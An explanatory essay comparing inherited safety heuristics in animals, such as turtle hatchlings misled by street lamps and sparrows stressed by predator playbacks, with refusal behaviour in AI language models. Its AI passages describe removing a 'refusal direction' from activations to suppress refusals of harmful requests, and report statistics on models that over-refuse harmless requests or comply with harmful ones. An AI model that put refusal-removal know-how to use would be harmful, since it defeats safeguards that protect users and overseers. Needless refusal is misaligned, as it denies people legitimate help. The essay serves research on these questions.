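# How inherited safety heuristics misfire in unfamiliar environments: evidence from animals and AI models

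## What an inherited safety heuristic is

A safety heuristic is a rule of thumb that triggers a protective response when a cue of danger is strong enough. Animals inherit such rules through natural selection, and AI models acquire comparable ones in training. For example, a chatbot that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent is following such a rule. Both kinds of rule rely on cues that accompanied danger in the conditions where the rule formed, and they can fail where those cues no longer accompany danger. Biologists have described such failures in animals since at least the 1970s and have carefully defined terms for them, while machine-learning researchers encountered a similar problem separately and use different terms.

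Sea turtle hatchlings emerge from the sand mostly at night and must reach the water quickly, because those that stay ashore die of exhaustion or dehydration, or are eaten by predators. They crawl toward the brightest part of the low horizon and away from dark shapes, which on a natural beach leads them to the sea. Where a street lamp or a hotel lights the land side, the same behaviour leads them inland. McNally, Oakley and colleagues (2026), in *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*, examined 1,048 nests in Florida from which hatchlings emerged between 2018 and 2023. At 377 nests (36%), at least five hatchlings left tracks that strayed from the path to the sea. Only 39% of the disoriented hatchlings reached the water.

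### Cue, threshold and response

The turtles' rule has three parts. The first is the cue, the observable feature that triggers the rule, which here is mainly brightness. *Understanding, Assessing, and Resolving Light-Pollution Problems on Sea Turtle Nesting Beaches* (Witherington, Martin and Trindell, 2014) reports that a hatchling in effect averages the light over a broad, flat band of its view. This band is about 180 degrees wide and, in loggerheads, reaches from 10 degrees below the horizon to 30 degrees above it. Blue and violet light attract hatchlings far more than red. Shape is a second cue, and hatchlings turn away from silhouettes and strongly patterned backgrounds.

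Brightness is useful to a turtle hatchling only as a cue to the direction of the water, which the hatchling often cannot see from low on the sand. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, make the general point that an animal has to choose before it can know the consequences, so the cues it uses are usually at least one step removed from the reason selection favoured the choice. A changed environment can make a safety heuristic fail only because of this separation between the cue and the reason.

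The threshold is the cue strength above which the animal gives the response. Witherington and colleagues report an experiment that comes close to measuring one. Hatchlings faced black and white stripes on one side, a plausible stand-in for the broken outline of a dune and its plants, and an evenly lit field on the other. They turned away from the stripes even when the striped side was twice as bright. At three times the brightness they crawled in no consistent direction, and at five times most of them crawled toward the stripes. So brightness begins to outweigh shape somewhere between a twofold and a fivefold difference, at least in that apparatus. The response depends on the contrast between directions rather than the absolute amount of light, which would explain why McNally and colleagues found more disorientation on nights with less moonlight, when a lamp stands out more against the dark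 sky.

The response is the hatchlings' crawl. Lamps change its direction but hardly affect how soon or how hard the hatchlings crawl. In this case the animal detects the cue correctly and performs the response well, but the response fails because the cue no longer indicates what it used to.

The turtle is a slightly awkward example because brightness marks the way out of danger, whereas more typical cues, such as an alarm call or a predator's smell, mark the danger itself. The heuristic has the same three parts in either case. *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory*, a 2022 review, lists three possible responses to a cue, which cover both kinds: approach, avoid or ignore.

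### How selection and training install a rule

Natural selection can produce turtles that find the sea even though the process involves no understanding of it. Hatchlings inherited different tendencies, and most of those that crawled inland died. Hatchlings that crawled toward the bright horizon more often lived to breed, so over many generations that tendency spread until nearly every hatchling had it.

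Natural selection also acted on the rule's weak points, if they came up often enough. Turtles have always lived under the moon, and a full moon over the land seldom leads hatchlings astray. *Why Are Lights on the Beach Bad for Sea Turtles?* (Witherington, 2022) explains that the moon usually stands above the horizon and that its light, passing through the atmosphere, brightens the competing directions too. Hatchlings are also only weakly drawn to yellowish light. Witherington and colleagues suggest that this may protect them from a rising or setting moon, which looks yellower near the horizon, though they have no direct evidence for this hypothesis. Electric lamps, which have existed for little more than a century, are neither as high as the moon usually is nor strong enough to brighten the other directions, but they are close enough to look bright to a hatchling.

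A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, acquires its safety heuristics through training. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers first set these by having the model predict huge amounts of text, then adjust them further so that it behaves as they want. One method is to show it examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals. Each example shifts the numbers slightly, making the model more likely to refuse similar requests. In another method, people compare several answers to the same request and pick the best one, or a second AI model does so according to written principles. Training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

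Developers often also add a safety classifier, a separate, smaller model trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. It screens requests or outputs and can block or reroute them. (Rerouting a flagged request to a less capable model is called a fallback.) A classifier fits the turtle's scheme. It computes a score from the text, someone chooses the score at which it acts, and the block is the response. In the main model, nobody writes down any of these three parts. The main model's cue is whatever distinguished the refused examples from the others during training, which may be a harmful purpose or little more than certain words that harmful requests tended to contain.

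Researchers can look for the cue inside the model. As a model reads a request it computes long lists of numbers, its activations. The usual recipe, which *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) follows, averages the activations over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the result to length one:

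$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

Here each $\mu$ is an average and $d$ is a direction in the space of activations. Such a direction is called a refusal direction if it also partly governs whether the model refuses. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, credits Arditi and colleagues with showing in 2024 that removing the refusal direction suppresses refusal of harmful requests and that adding it makes models refuse harmless ones. When *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the removal, the model's refusal rate fell from 68% to 20% on harmful requests and stayed at zero on harmless ones.

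The definition includes "partly" because refusal may involve more than one direction. According to *Minionese*, one group argued in 2025 that whole families of directions can produce refusal. Another found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a model may still represent a request as harmful after a manipulated prompt has stopped it from refusing. If that is right, detecting a cue and responding to it are separable in language models, much as they are in animals, and one can fail while the other still works.

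Neither selection nor training tests a rule outside the conditions that shaped it. Selection could not favour turtles that ignore lamps before lamps existed, and training adjusts a model using only the examples and feedback it receives. Developers have an advantage because they can test a model on new kinds of request before releasing it, but they can test only the kinds someone has thought of.

The machine-learning term for the resulting gap is distribution shift: a difference between the situations in which a rule was formed and those in which it is used. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, give the example of an image classifier that learns to recognise chairs and bicycles from photographs and then does badly on paintings of them. In symbols, with $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the correct answer,

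$$P_{\text{training}}(X, Y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(X, Y).$$

The two sides can differ in more than one way. With the paintings, the inputs have changed but the correct label for a chair has not. In other cases, a feature that went along with the correct answer during training stops doing so, which Liu and colleagues class as spurious correlation. The lit beach is closer to this second case, because the brighter direction used to be seaward but no longer is beside a hotel.

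### Mismatch and trap

The broadest biological term is evolutionary mismatch. ProSocial World's *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (2024) defines it by a trait, the environment in which the trait evolved, and a second environment in which the trait does harm that it did not do in the first. The trait need not have been useful in the first environment. For example, birds on remote islands often have no fear of mammalian predators. Fearlessness may have left them freer to do other things, or fear may have decayed through mutation once the birds no longer needed it. In either case, the mismatch begins when predators arrive.

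An evolutionary trap is a narrower concept. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) introduced the term in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*. It applies when humans have suddenly altered an environment so that a formerly reliable cue no longer goes with a good outcome, and organisms that still respond to the cue survive or reproduce less well. The decision can be any kind, such as when to migrate or what to eat. If the decision is a choice of habitat, the trap is called an ecological trap, an older term that now refers to a subtype. A bird drawn to nest in a field where mowers will destroy the nest could be an example. A hatchling crawling toward a lamp is choosing a direction rather than a place to live, so only "evolutionary trap" fits.

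Later work made preference central to the definition. Robertson and Hutto call a trap "severe" when the animal prefers the worse option, and "equal-preference" when it cannot tell the worse option from the better and takes either. Severe traps do more damage because they draw animals away from good options that are still available. On the strict reading, which requires the animal to prefer the harmful option, the fearless island bird has a mismatch but is not in a trap, because it fails to avoid rats and cats but is not attracted to them. Usage varies, however, and *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019) counts some failures to avoid new predators as signs of a trap. The strict reading is still worth keeping for safety heuristics, because failing to respond to a danger requires a different remedy from being drawn towards it.

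Robertson and Hutto set three criteria for showing that a trap exists. Animals must prefer one option or fail to distinguish between two, survival or reproduction must differ between the options, and the preferred option, if there is one, must be the worse one. Of 45 papers published by 2006 that claimed an ecological trap, or that others cited as showing one, only eight measured preference acceptably and only five met all the criteria.

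Studies most often failed to demonstrate preference. Many researchers inferred it from high densities of animals or nests, but weaker animals may crowd into a poor habitat because stronger ones have driven them out of a good one. Five studies set out artificial nests and recorded how often predators found them, which doesn't show where birds would have chosen to nest. In one of the better demonstrations, Weldon and Haddad cut clearings with more or less forest edge to study indigo buntings. Older males, which can claim the territories they want, favoured the clearings with more edge and returned to them more consistently, yet birds there raised fewer young.

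The evidence has grown since. Robertson and Blumstein searched 594 papers and found 43 that clearly demonstrated a trap in species with an assessed conservation status, covering 100 species. They included equal-preference traps, so some of the traps they counted may not be severe.

The turtles meet the strict standard fairly well. Hatchlings move toward artificial light in both laboratory and field experiments, which establishes the preference. The harm is also clear, with thousands of deaths a year in Florida according to the Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission's *Artificial Lighting and Sea Turtle Hatchling Behavior*. The long-term effect on turtle numbers is much less certain. *Impacts of artificial light at night in marine ecosystems* points out that turtles can take decades to mature and that most studies cover a single beach or a single season.

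### Misfires and ordinary errors

A bad outcome does not by itself show that a rule has stopped working. ProSocial World describes aquatic insects that fly to new ponds in every generation to lay their eggs. Some ponds hold fish, which eat the larvae. The insects have evolved ways of picking ponds without fish, but these are far from reliable, so each generation loses some of its young. This happens even though the mix of ponds has not changed, and the rule may be about as good as the cues allow.

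Hatchlings also make errors under natural light. A rising or setting moon can be the brightest thing on the horizon, whether it is over land or sea. Witherington and colleagues describe a test on an east-facing beach as the moon set over the land. Hatchlings with a clear view crawled to the sea. Others, surrounded by wax paper that let light through but blurred every shape, headed toward the moon. Seeing shapes evidently corrects for misleading brightness in such cases, though no set of cues is right every time.

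An inherited safety heuristic misfires when it does worse, in the environment where its bearer uses it, than an alternative the bearer could have had. That alternative must use information the bearer can get. Adult female turtles returning to the water after nesting steer by brightness, as hatchlings do, but lamps misdirect the adults much less often than they misdirect hatchlings on the same beaches. This suggests that a turtle's senses can support a safer rule, though adults have experience of the sea that hatchlings lack.

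Telling misfires from errors therefore requires comparing rates against a baseline. Hirama, Witherington and colleagues (2021) provided one in *Environmental factors predicting the orientation of sea turtle hatchlings* by measuring how closely hatchlings kept to a common direction at 87 nests on a beach with little or no artificial light. Tracks spread less at nests closer to the dune. The rule thus produces some scatter even in its proper setting, and only the additional scatter on lit beaches is evidence of misfires caused by artificial light.

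The same test applies to a chatbot that refuses a harmless question. If the question reads exactly like those that people with bad intentions send, the chatbot may have to refuse it in order to refuse theirs. The refusal is a misfire only if another workable rule, applied to the same text, would have let the chatbot answer this question and still refuse the dangerous ones. How many harmless questions it is acceptable to refuse depends on how often real danger comes up and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

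## The best alarm threshold and how a changed environment breaks it

Any alarm that relies on uncertain evidence makes two kinds of mistake, and reducing one usually increases the other. Signal detection theory gives a formula for the best compromise. Psychologists developed the theory in the 1950s and 1960s to study how people pick faint signals out of noise, and biologists later used it to work out when an animal should flee.

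### The threshold rule

Suppose a grazing animal hears a rustle in the grass. Predators tend to make louder rustles than harmless animals do, but some rustles could come from either. Whatever its threshold for fleeing, the animal will sometimes flee when there is no predator (a false alarm) and sometimes stay when there is one (a miss). A lower threshold leads to fewer misses but more false alarms.

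Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, set out the standard rule for an animal choosing between feeding and fleeing. The animal does best on average if it flees whenever

$$\frac{P(x \mid \text{danger})}{P(x \mid \text{safe})} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

$x$ is the strength of the cue, such as the loudness of the rustle. $P(x \mid \text{danger})$ is how often dangerous situations produce a cue of that strength, and $P(x \mid \text{safe})$ is how often safe ones do. (For a cue that varies continuously, these are probability densities.) Their ratio, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more typical the cue is of danger than of safety. On the right-hand side, $p$ is the probability of danger before the animal hears anything, so $(1-p)/p$ is the odds of safety. $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is what the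 animal loses by fleeing when there is no predator, compared with continuing to feed. $C_{\text{miss}}$ is what it loses by staying when there is one, compared with fleeing.

The threshold is the cue strength at which the two sides are equal. If danger becomes rarer or false alarms become more harmful, the right-hand side grows and the animal should wait for a stronger cue. If misses become more harmful, it should flee at a weaker one. Animals don't need to calculate the threshold, because selection favours those whose thresholds happen to be near the best value. In a language model, the developers' choices in effect determine how much each kind of error counts. For instance, training examples with many refusals and few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones penalise false alarms only lightly.

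### Why a good alarm is often wrong

Randolph Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), imagines an impala that hears a noise behind a bush, which might be a lion. Running away uses 300 kilocalories, while failing to run from an attack does harm equivalent to 300,000 kilocalories on average. If running gives complete protection, the impala should run whenever the chance of a lion exceeds one in 1,000. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 flights will be false alarms. Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle: when a defence does much less harm than it prevents, a well-adjusted alarm will often go off when there is no danger.

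The figure of 999 applies only to the weakest noise worth running from. Louder noises are more likely to come from a lion, so the proportion of false alarms among all the impala's flights will be lower, sometimes much lower.

Evolutionary psychologists call the same idea error management theory. In *The evolution of error* (2013), Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues state that when the truth is uncertain and one error is more harmful than the other, a bias towards the less harmful error can be the best strategy. For example, people mistake sticks for snakes more often than the reverse.

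An animal with such a bias could judge the risk correctly and act cautiously anyway, or it could overestimate the risk and act on the overestimate. Its behaviour would look the same in both cases. Johnson and colleagues think many human biases are of the second kind, because brains are poor at keeping track of rare events and their consequences, and a built-in overestimate may be quicker and take less processing. They cite a 1992 model by Bouskila and Blumstein in which animals that overestimated the risk of predation died less often than animals that judged it accurately. Similarly, a language model that refuses a harmless request may represent the request as harmful, or it may represent it as harmless and refuse anyway. Both are possible if harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in the model's activations, as some researchers have found.

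The smoke detector principle is easy to overuse, because assuming that a miss is harmful enough will justify almost any number of false alarms. The actual harm is seldom known. Nesse also looked for data on how strong the cues from real dangers and from harmless things are, and found none for any biological defence. The principle therefore explains why frequent false alarms can be normal, but it can't show that a particular animal's false alarms are normal.

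### A worked example

Suppose cues from safe situations follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and cues from dangerous situations follow the same curve shifted to mean 2. Trimmer and colleagues also use these two curves. Suppose too that danger is present in 1% of encounters ($p = 0.01$) and that a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm.

With these curves the likelihood ratio at cue strength $x$ is $e^{2x-2}$. The right-hand side of the rule is $99 \times 1/1000 = 0.099$. Setting the two equal gives the best threshold:

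$$e^{2x-2} = 0.099 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.099 \approx -0.16$$

This threshold is slightly below the cue's average level in safe encounters, and no other threshold does better with this cue. An animal that uses it flees in 56% of safe encounters and misses 1.6% of dangers. Over 10,000 encounters, it would flee about 5,565 times when there was no danger and 98 times when there was, or about 57 false alarms for each true one. When the cue is exactly at the threshold, the chance of danger is one in a thousand, as it is for Nesse's impala.

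A better cue would help far more. The usual measure of discriminability, $d'$, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, which here is 2. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, points out that when the two curves are further apart, false alarms can fall without loss of safety. If $d'$ were 4, the best threshold would be 1.42, and false alarms would drop from 56% to 8% and misses from 1.6% to 0.5%.

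### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the animal keeps its old threshold of −0.16 while one feature of the environment changes. In the table, cost is the average per encounter, where one false alarm counts as 1. In the original environment, the cost would be 0.99 for an animal that always fled and 10 for one that never did.

| Environment | False alarms at old threshold | Misses at old threshold | Cost at old threshold | Best threshold | Cost at best threshold |
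|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56% | 1.6% | 0.71 | −0.16 | 0.71 |
| Danger falls to 1 in 10,000 | 56% | 1.6% | 0.56 | 2.15 | 0.07 |
| Safe cues drift up to mean 1 | 88% | 1.6% | 1.02 | −0.81 | 0.98 |
| Dangerous cues fall to mean 0 | 56% | 44% | 4.94 | none (always flee) | 0.99 |

When danger becomes a hundred times rarer, the cue is as informative as before, but an animal that keeps the old threshold loses about eight times as much as one using the best threshold for the new conditions. It even loses more than an animal that ignores every cue, which would lose only 0.10. The best threshold would miss 56% of the dangers, which makes sense when there are so few of them. These results fit the suggestion that fearlessness left island birds freer to do other things. A chatbot would have the same problem if dangerous requests were much more common in its training examples than among its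 users' requests.

Raising the threshold fixes this failure, and many animals can adjust their thresholds within a lifetime. Nesse describes how repeated exposure to a cue without harm makes the response weaker or harder to trigger, while each narrow escape makes it easier to trigger. But the adjustment can go wrong. Nesse suggests that people who have a panic attack react as if they had met a real predator, which lowers the threshold and makes the next attack more likely. An animal that always flees at once may also never find out that what it fled from was harmless.

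The second change, in which safe cues drift upwards, represents an environment full of harmless things that look dangerous. False alarms rise to 88%. Raising the threshold enough to bring them back to 56% would let 12% of dangers through and increase the animal's losses from 1.02 to about 1.8. The best threshold is now lower than the old one, at −0.81, where the animal flees from 97% of safe cues, but moving to it barely reduces the animal's losses. The means are now only one standard deviation apart, so the cue holds less information than it did, and no choice of threshold can restore that information.

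The last row could describe a new predator that makes no more noise than a harmless animal. The two curves coincide, $d'$ is zero, and the old threshold misses 44% of dangers. Fleeing from everything would do much less harm than keeping the old rule, but an animal that always flees no longer detects danger, and it cannot eat. Similarly, a chatbot that refused every request would be useless. In this case and the previous one, the animal needs another cue, such as a smell or a shape, that still separates danger from safety.

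Ehlman, Trimmer and Sih (2019), in *Prey Responses to Exotic Predators*, modelled prey meeting unfamiliar predators and found that prey from environments where danger was easy to recognise can be more at risk than prey from environments where it was hard to recognise. The simple rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a new predator's cues average 1, halfway between the safe and dangerous means of the original example. Prey with $d' = 2$ and a threshold of −0.16 miss it 12% of the time. Prey with $d' = 4$, whose better discrimination allows a higher threshold of 1.42, miss it 66% of the time. The first group misses the new predator less often because its lower threshold makes it respond to a wider range of cues.

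### When caution uses up reserves

The analysis so far has held the costs fixed as the probability of danger changes. Trimmer and colleagues object that this is often wrong for real animals, because an animal that flees today has to feed tomorrow, possibly among the same predators. They argue that in such conditions more danger can make boldness the better policy, the opposite of what the standard rule predicts.

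In Trimmer and colleagues' model, an animal uses one unit of reserves each time step and gains two when it feeds. It dies if it feeds while a predator is present or if its reserves reach zero, and it breeds if its reserves reach ten units. They calculated the threshold that gives the best chance of breeding at each level of reserves. They call this approach state-dependent detection theory because the best threshold depends on the animal's state. When they raised the probability of danger from 5% to 10% and then 20%, the best thresholds went up.

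The standard rule gives a very different result. At five units of reserves and 10% danger, the animal's chance of breeding is 0.86 if it drops to four units and 0.90 if it climbs to six. If those chances stayed constant, the standard rule would lower the threshold from 1.04 at 5% danger to 0.26 at 20%. But permanent danger changes them. Surviving the present encounter is worth less when more encounters follow, so the animal loses less from a miss. Fleeing also only postpones the risk and leaves the animal with lower reserves for the next encounter.

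The inequality at the start of this section still holds at each step, provided the losses include future ones. But more danger doesn't always call for more caution, or always for less. When Trimmer and colleagues added a risk of death that behaviour could not influence, such as disease, the best threshold first fell as danger increased and then rose. Prey should be bold when predators are very rare, wary when they are somewhat more common, and bold again when they are very common.

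The reversal in the foraging model occurs only when fleeing leaves the animal worse placed for later decisions and the danger also lasts. If fleeing doesn't change the animal's reserves, the standard result returns. If the danger will soon pass, waiting in safety is sensible even for a hungry animal. Biegler and Brandtzæg (2024), in *Time-variant payoffs and signal detection theory*, add that the best bias can also reverse when payoffs change within a single decision.

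Some evidence suggests that real animals behave this way. Trimmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which cichlid fish that were used to high risk reacted less strongly to alarm cues than fish that were used to low risk. They acknowledge that the wider evidence is mixed.

The standard rule suits decisions that an animal makes once, such as whether a young male salmon matures early and small or late and large. It also suits repeated decisions when a false alarm does not affect the next decision. Most requests to a chatbot are like this, because refusing one does not reduce the model's ability to answer the next. The state-dependent version may be a better guide for an AI agent with a limited number of steps to finish a task, or for a company that loses some customers with every needless refusal.

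The objection also means that an animal's behaviour alone does not show whether its alarm is misfiring. An animal that feeds calmly among predators may have a faulty alarm, or it may have one that suits a place where danger is constant and food is short.

### Five ways to fail

The rule uses a cue, a probability and two costs, and it leads to a response. Any of these five can stop matching the environment, and each mismatch is a different kind of failure.

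| Failure | What has changed | Would a new threshold help? |
|---|---|---|
| Over-triggering | Danger is rarer, false alarms cost more, or harmless things give off the cue | Yes in the first two cases, hardly at all in the third |
| Under-triggering: missing cue | The danger gives off little or none of the old cue | Only at the price of many more false alarms |
| Under-triggering: discounted cue | The cue is strong enough, but other information makes danger seem unlikely | Partly, but the mistaken estimate remains |
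| Exaggerated response to an artificial cue | The cue is stronger than any in the original environment | Rarely, because the cue lies far above any normal threshold |
| Response mismatch | The response no longer reduces the harm | No |

The first two rows follow from the worked example. A discounted cue acts through $p$. An animal or a model may use its surroundings to estimate how likely danger is. If danger seems a hundred times rarer than usual, the best threshold in the example rises from −0.16 to 2.15, and a cue of strength 2, which is typical of danger, produces no response. Not responding is correct if the surroundings really are that safe, but a serious mistake if they only appear to be.

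The fourth failure comes from how a rule responds to cues outside the range in which it formed. In the example, the likelihood ratio $e^{2x-2}$ is about 7 at a cue strength of 2 and about 22,000 at a strength of 6. Only about 3 in 100,000 dangerous situations would produce a cue that strong, and safe ones practically never would, so selection had almost no opportunity to correct the response there. An artificial object that produces such a cue can set off a very strong reaction whether or not it has anything to do with danger. The turtle hatchling crawling towards a street lamp is an example of this failure, although hatchlings use brightness to find safety rather than to detect a threat. Biologists call such a cue a supernormal stimulus if it draws a stronger response than the natural one.

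Response mismatch comes from the cost of a miss, which the rule measures against the outcome of responding. Nesse (2004), in *Nesse's Laws for deciding when it is safe to use drugs*, gives a version that makes this explicit. For a single kind of harm it is

$$C_D < p_H \left( C_{H,\,\text{without}} - C_{H,\,\text{with}} \right)$$

where $C_D$ is the cost of the defence, $p_H$ is the probability of the harm given the cue, and the two terms in brackets are the cost of the harm without the defence and with it. If a changed environment makes the defence useless, the bracket shrinks to zero and the defence isn't worth any cost, however certain the danger. The animal may have detected the danger perfectly well, but it needs to do something else about it.

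An adversary can cause any of the failures in the table, so adversarial exploitation has no row of its own. For example, an adversary can imitate a danger cue to set off a false alarm, hide a real cue, or supply a reason to discount it.

Greggor and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, sort animals' mistakes by outcome instead. Their matrix combines three responses (approach, avoid or ignore) with three kinds of thing an animal might meet (beneficial, neutral or harmful). Three of the nine combinations are correct. They group the rest into three types of error:

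- avoiding or ignoring something beneficial, such as good restored habitat;
- approaching or failing to avoid something harmful, such as a new toxic food;
- reacting to something neutral, such as passing tourists.

The matrix improves on a plain count of false alarms because it separates avoiding a neutral thing from avoiding a beneficial one. Both are over-triggering, but an animal that flees from good food loses the food and the energy spent fleeing. But the matrix puts a predator that gives off no familiar cue in the same cell as a predator whose cue the animal discounts, though the two call for different remedies. It also omits response mismatch, because an animal that tries to avoid a harmful thing has chosen correctly even if its way of avoiding it no longer works. Greggor and colleagues note elsewhere that an animal can rightly approach a food item and then use the wrong method of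 attack. They want to know what animals can learn from their mistakes, and for that purpose the outcome matters more than the cause.

*Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* extends signal detection theory to the three responses in the matrix and separates severe mistakes from moderate ones. In the simplest case, the third response requires a second threshold, so there is one between approaching and ignoring and another between ignoring and avoiding. An animal that ignores a predator is one threshold away from the correct response, which is to avoid it, while an animal that approaches the predator is two thresholds away.

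### One dial or two

If over- and under-triggering are opposite ends of a single scale from cautious to permissive, language models that refuse more harmless requests should comply with fewer harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested this on 21 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. They measured how often each model refused harmless requests (over-refusal) and how often it produced unsafe content in response to harmful ones (harmful compliance). Two of the tested models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, also judged the answers.

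The correlation between the two rates was −0.032, practically zero. The table gives both rates for four contrasting models on OR-Bench, a test set that includes many harmless requests worded much like dangerous ones. The last column is a rough estimate of discriminability from the two rates.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Implied $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 |
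| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 |
| Airavata | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 |

Llama and DeepSeek seem to differ mainly in their thresholds. Their discriminability is similar, but Llama has a much lower threshold for treating a request as dangerous. A difference in threshold alone can't explain the results for Qwen and Airavata, since Qwen does well on both measures and Airavata does badly on both. A higher threshold would reduce Airavata's needless refusals but would let even more harmful requests through.

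The estimates of $d'$ assume normal curves with equal variance, as in the worked example, and count every safe answer to a harmful request as a detection. But a model can answer such a request safely without refusing it, so the estimates are probably somewhat too high. The estimate for Qwen is especially imprecise because the margin of error on its harmful compliance rate (0.31 percentage points) is larger than the rate itself.

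Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that safety has two dimensions and that a model's refusal rate is almost useless for predicting its resistance to harmful requests. The first conclusion agrees with signal detection theory, whose two dimensions are threshold and discriminability. But a developer may still be unable to reduce one kind of error in a given model without increasing the other. The two error rates would be negatively correlated across models that differ only in threshold, and positively correlated across models that differ only in discriminability. If models differ in both, the correlation can be near zero even if every model faces a strict trade-off.

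The near-zero correlation also depends heavily on Airavata. Without that model, the OR-Bench rates that Al Hasan and Biswas list for each model give a correlation of about −0.4, a moderate trade-off that could still be chance with so few models. The audit clearly shows that some models make both errors more often than others, but it is weak evidence that the two errors are unrelated.

The measurements also have limits. The two judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (0.356), mainly because they treated partial or heavily qualified answers differently. All the requests were in English. Most of the models have only seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and are much smaller and older than the leading models of late 2026.

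The few larger models in the audit differ from smaller ones both in their threshold and in how well they separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Llama-3.3-70B refused only 0.26% of the harmless requests, far fewer than Llama-3-8B, but complied with 4.36% of the harmful ones, which is mostly what a higher threshold would produce. The 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with about half as many harmful requests as the 7-billion version (15.69%) and refused slightly fewer harmless ones (0.13%). A change of threshold alone cannot lower both rates, so the larger DeepSeek model must be better at separating the two kinds of request.

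## Over-triggering: protective responses to harmless things

A false alarm harms an animal even when nothing else goes wrong. Biologists struggle to measure this harm in the wild because the sounds and smells of predators usually come with real predators. When a nest fails, they often can't tell whether a predator took the young or the parents' caution left them cold and hungry. In *Perceived Predation Risk Reduces the Number of Offspring Songbirds Produce per Year*, Zanette, White and colleagues (2011) separated the two causes in song sparrows nesting in shrubs on small islands off British Columbia.

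### Sparrows that heard predators

The researchers put electric fencing and netting around every nest, and continuous video confirmed that predators took no eggs or chicks. They played recordings through loudspeakers for the whole 130-day breeding season. Twelve females heard predators, including hawks, owls and raccoons, and another twelve heard harmless animals, such as geese, loons and seals. The team matched each predator with a harmless animal that sounds similar, such as a raven's caw with a goose's honk. The recordings played every few minutes, day and night, for four days at a time, with four days of silence in between.

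The females that heard predators produced 40% fewer young over the year, roughly four each instead of six. They laid fewer eggs, a larger share of the eggs failed to hatch, and more of the nestlings died. The birds' behaviour explains much of this. Females in the predator group nested in denser, thornier vegetation, flew off sooner when a person approached, sat on their eggs for shorter spells and stayed away longer. The parents also brought food less often, and their broods weighed less and lost heat faster. Zanette and colleagues link the deaths of very young nestlings mainly to cold, and later deaths mainly to low weight.

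The sparrows' rule works well under normal conditions. Song sparrows on these islands normally lose at least half their young to predators, and a hawk's call usually means that there is a hawk. The experimenters deliberately broke that connection, so the study measures the harm done by prolonged false alarms ($C_{\text{false alarm}}$ in the threshold rule). That harm is far greater than the little energy that Nesse's impala loses by running from nothing.

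Commenting on the study in Milius's *Mere fear shrinks bird families*, the ornithologist Sönke Eggers asks whether predators would have eaten the lost chicks anyway. If so, fear reduces the number of young that wild sparrows raise by less than 40%, because some of the chicks that die of cold would have died regardless. The objection matters for estimating the effect of fear where predators are common. It matters much less for over-triggering, where there is no predator to take the chicks and the alarm causes the whole loss. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study covered only 24 females in one season, but in a later playback experiment, hearing predators also reduced the number of young that went on to join the breeding population, by 53%.

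### Harmless visitors and good habitat

Tourists create a similar situation. The endangered yellow-eyed penguin nests near beaches in New Zealand that people visit to see it. At a site with unregulated tourism, the penguins bred less successfully and raised lighter chicks than at a neighbouring site that people entered only for monitoring. Lighter chicks are less likely to survive their first year. The penguins at the tourist site also had a stronger hormonal response to stress, which suggests that frequent visits had sensitised them, even though repeated harmless exposure often weakens an alarm response.

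Two beaches can differ in many ways besides tourist numbers, so changing access at one beach is a better test than comparing two. *Effects of unregulated visitor access on chick fledging mass and survival* (Bell, Young and colleagues, 2020) compared chicks at Boulder Beach in the five years before it closed to the public and the first five years of the closure, with nearby Sandfly Bay, which stayed open and busy, as a baseline. Chicks at Boulder Beach did not become heavier or survive better after the closure. But survival fell at Sandfly Bay over the same period and held steady at Boulder Beach, so Bell and colleagues conclude that the closure probably prevented a decline. Their conclusion is reasonable, but with only one closed beach and one open beach, the difference could have another local cause.

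People can affect animals that don't see them. *Out of sight but not out of harm's way* (Watson, Bolton and Monaghan, 2014) reports on storm petrels in Shetland, which are active at night and nest in cavities. Eggs hatched equally well where visitor pressure was high and where it was low, but more nestlings died where it was high.

Other populations show little or no harm from visitors. Yellow-eyed penguins on subantarctic islands react to people, but a comparison of disturbed and undisturbed sites found no difference in nesting success, possibly because few tourists come. Humboldt penguins respond to a person more than 150 metres from the nest and can take half an hour to recover, while Snares penguins seem almost indifferent outside their immediate colony. In city parks, *Human recreational activity does not influence open cup avian nest survival* found no effect on the nests of birds that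 build in the open. Birds that nest in parks may have got used to people, or the more nervous ones may have settled elsewhere. In either case, harmless visitors cause harmful false alarms only if the animal has a low threshold for reacting to people and meets them often.

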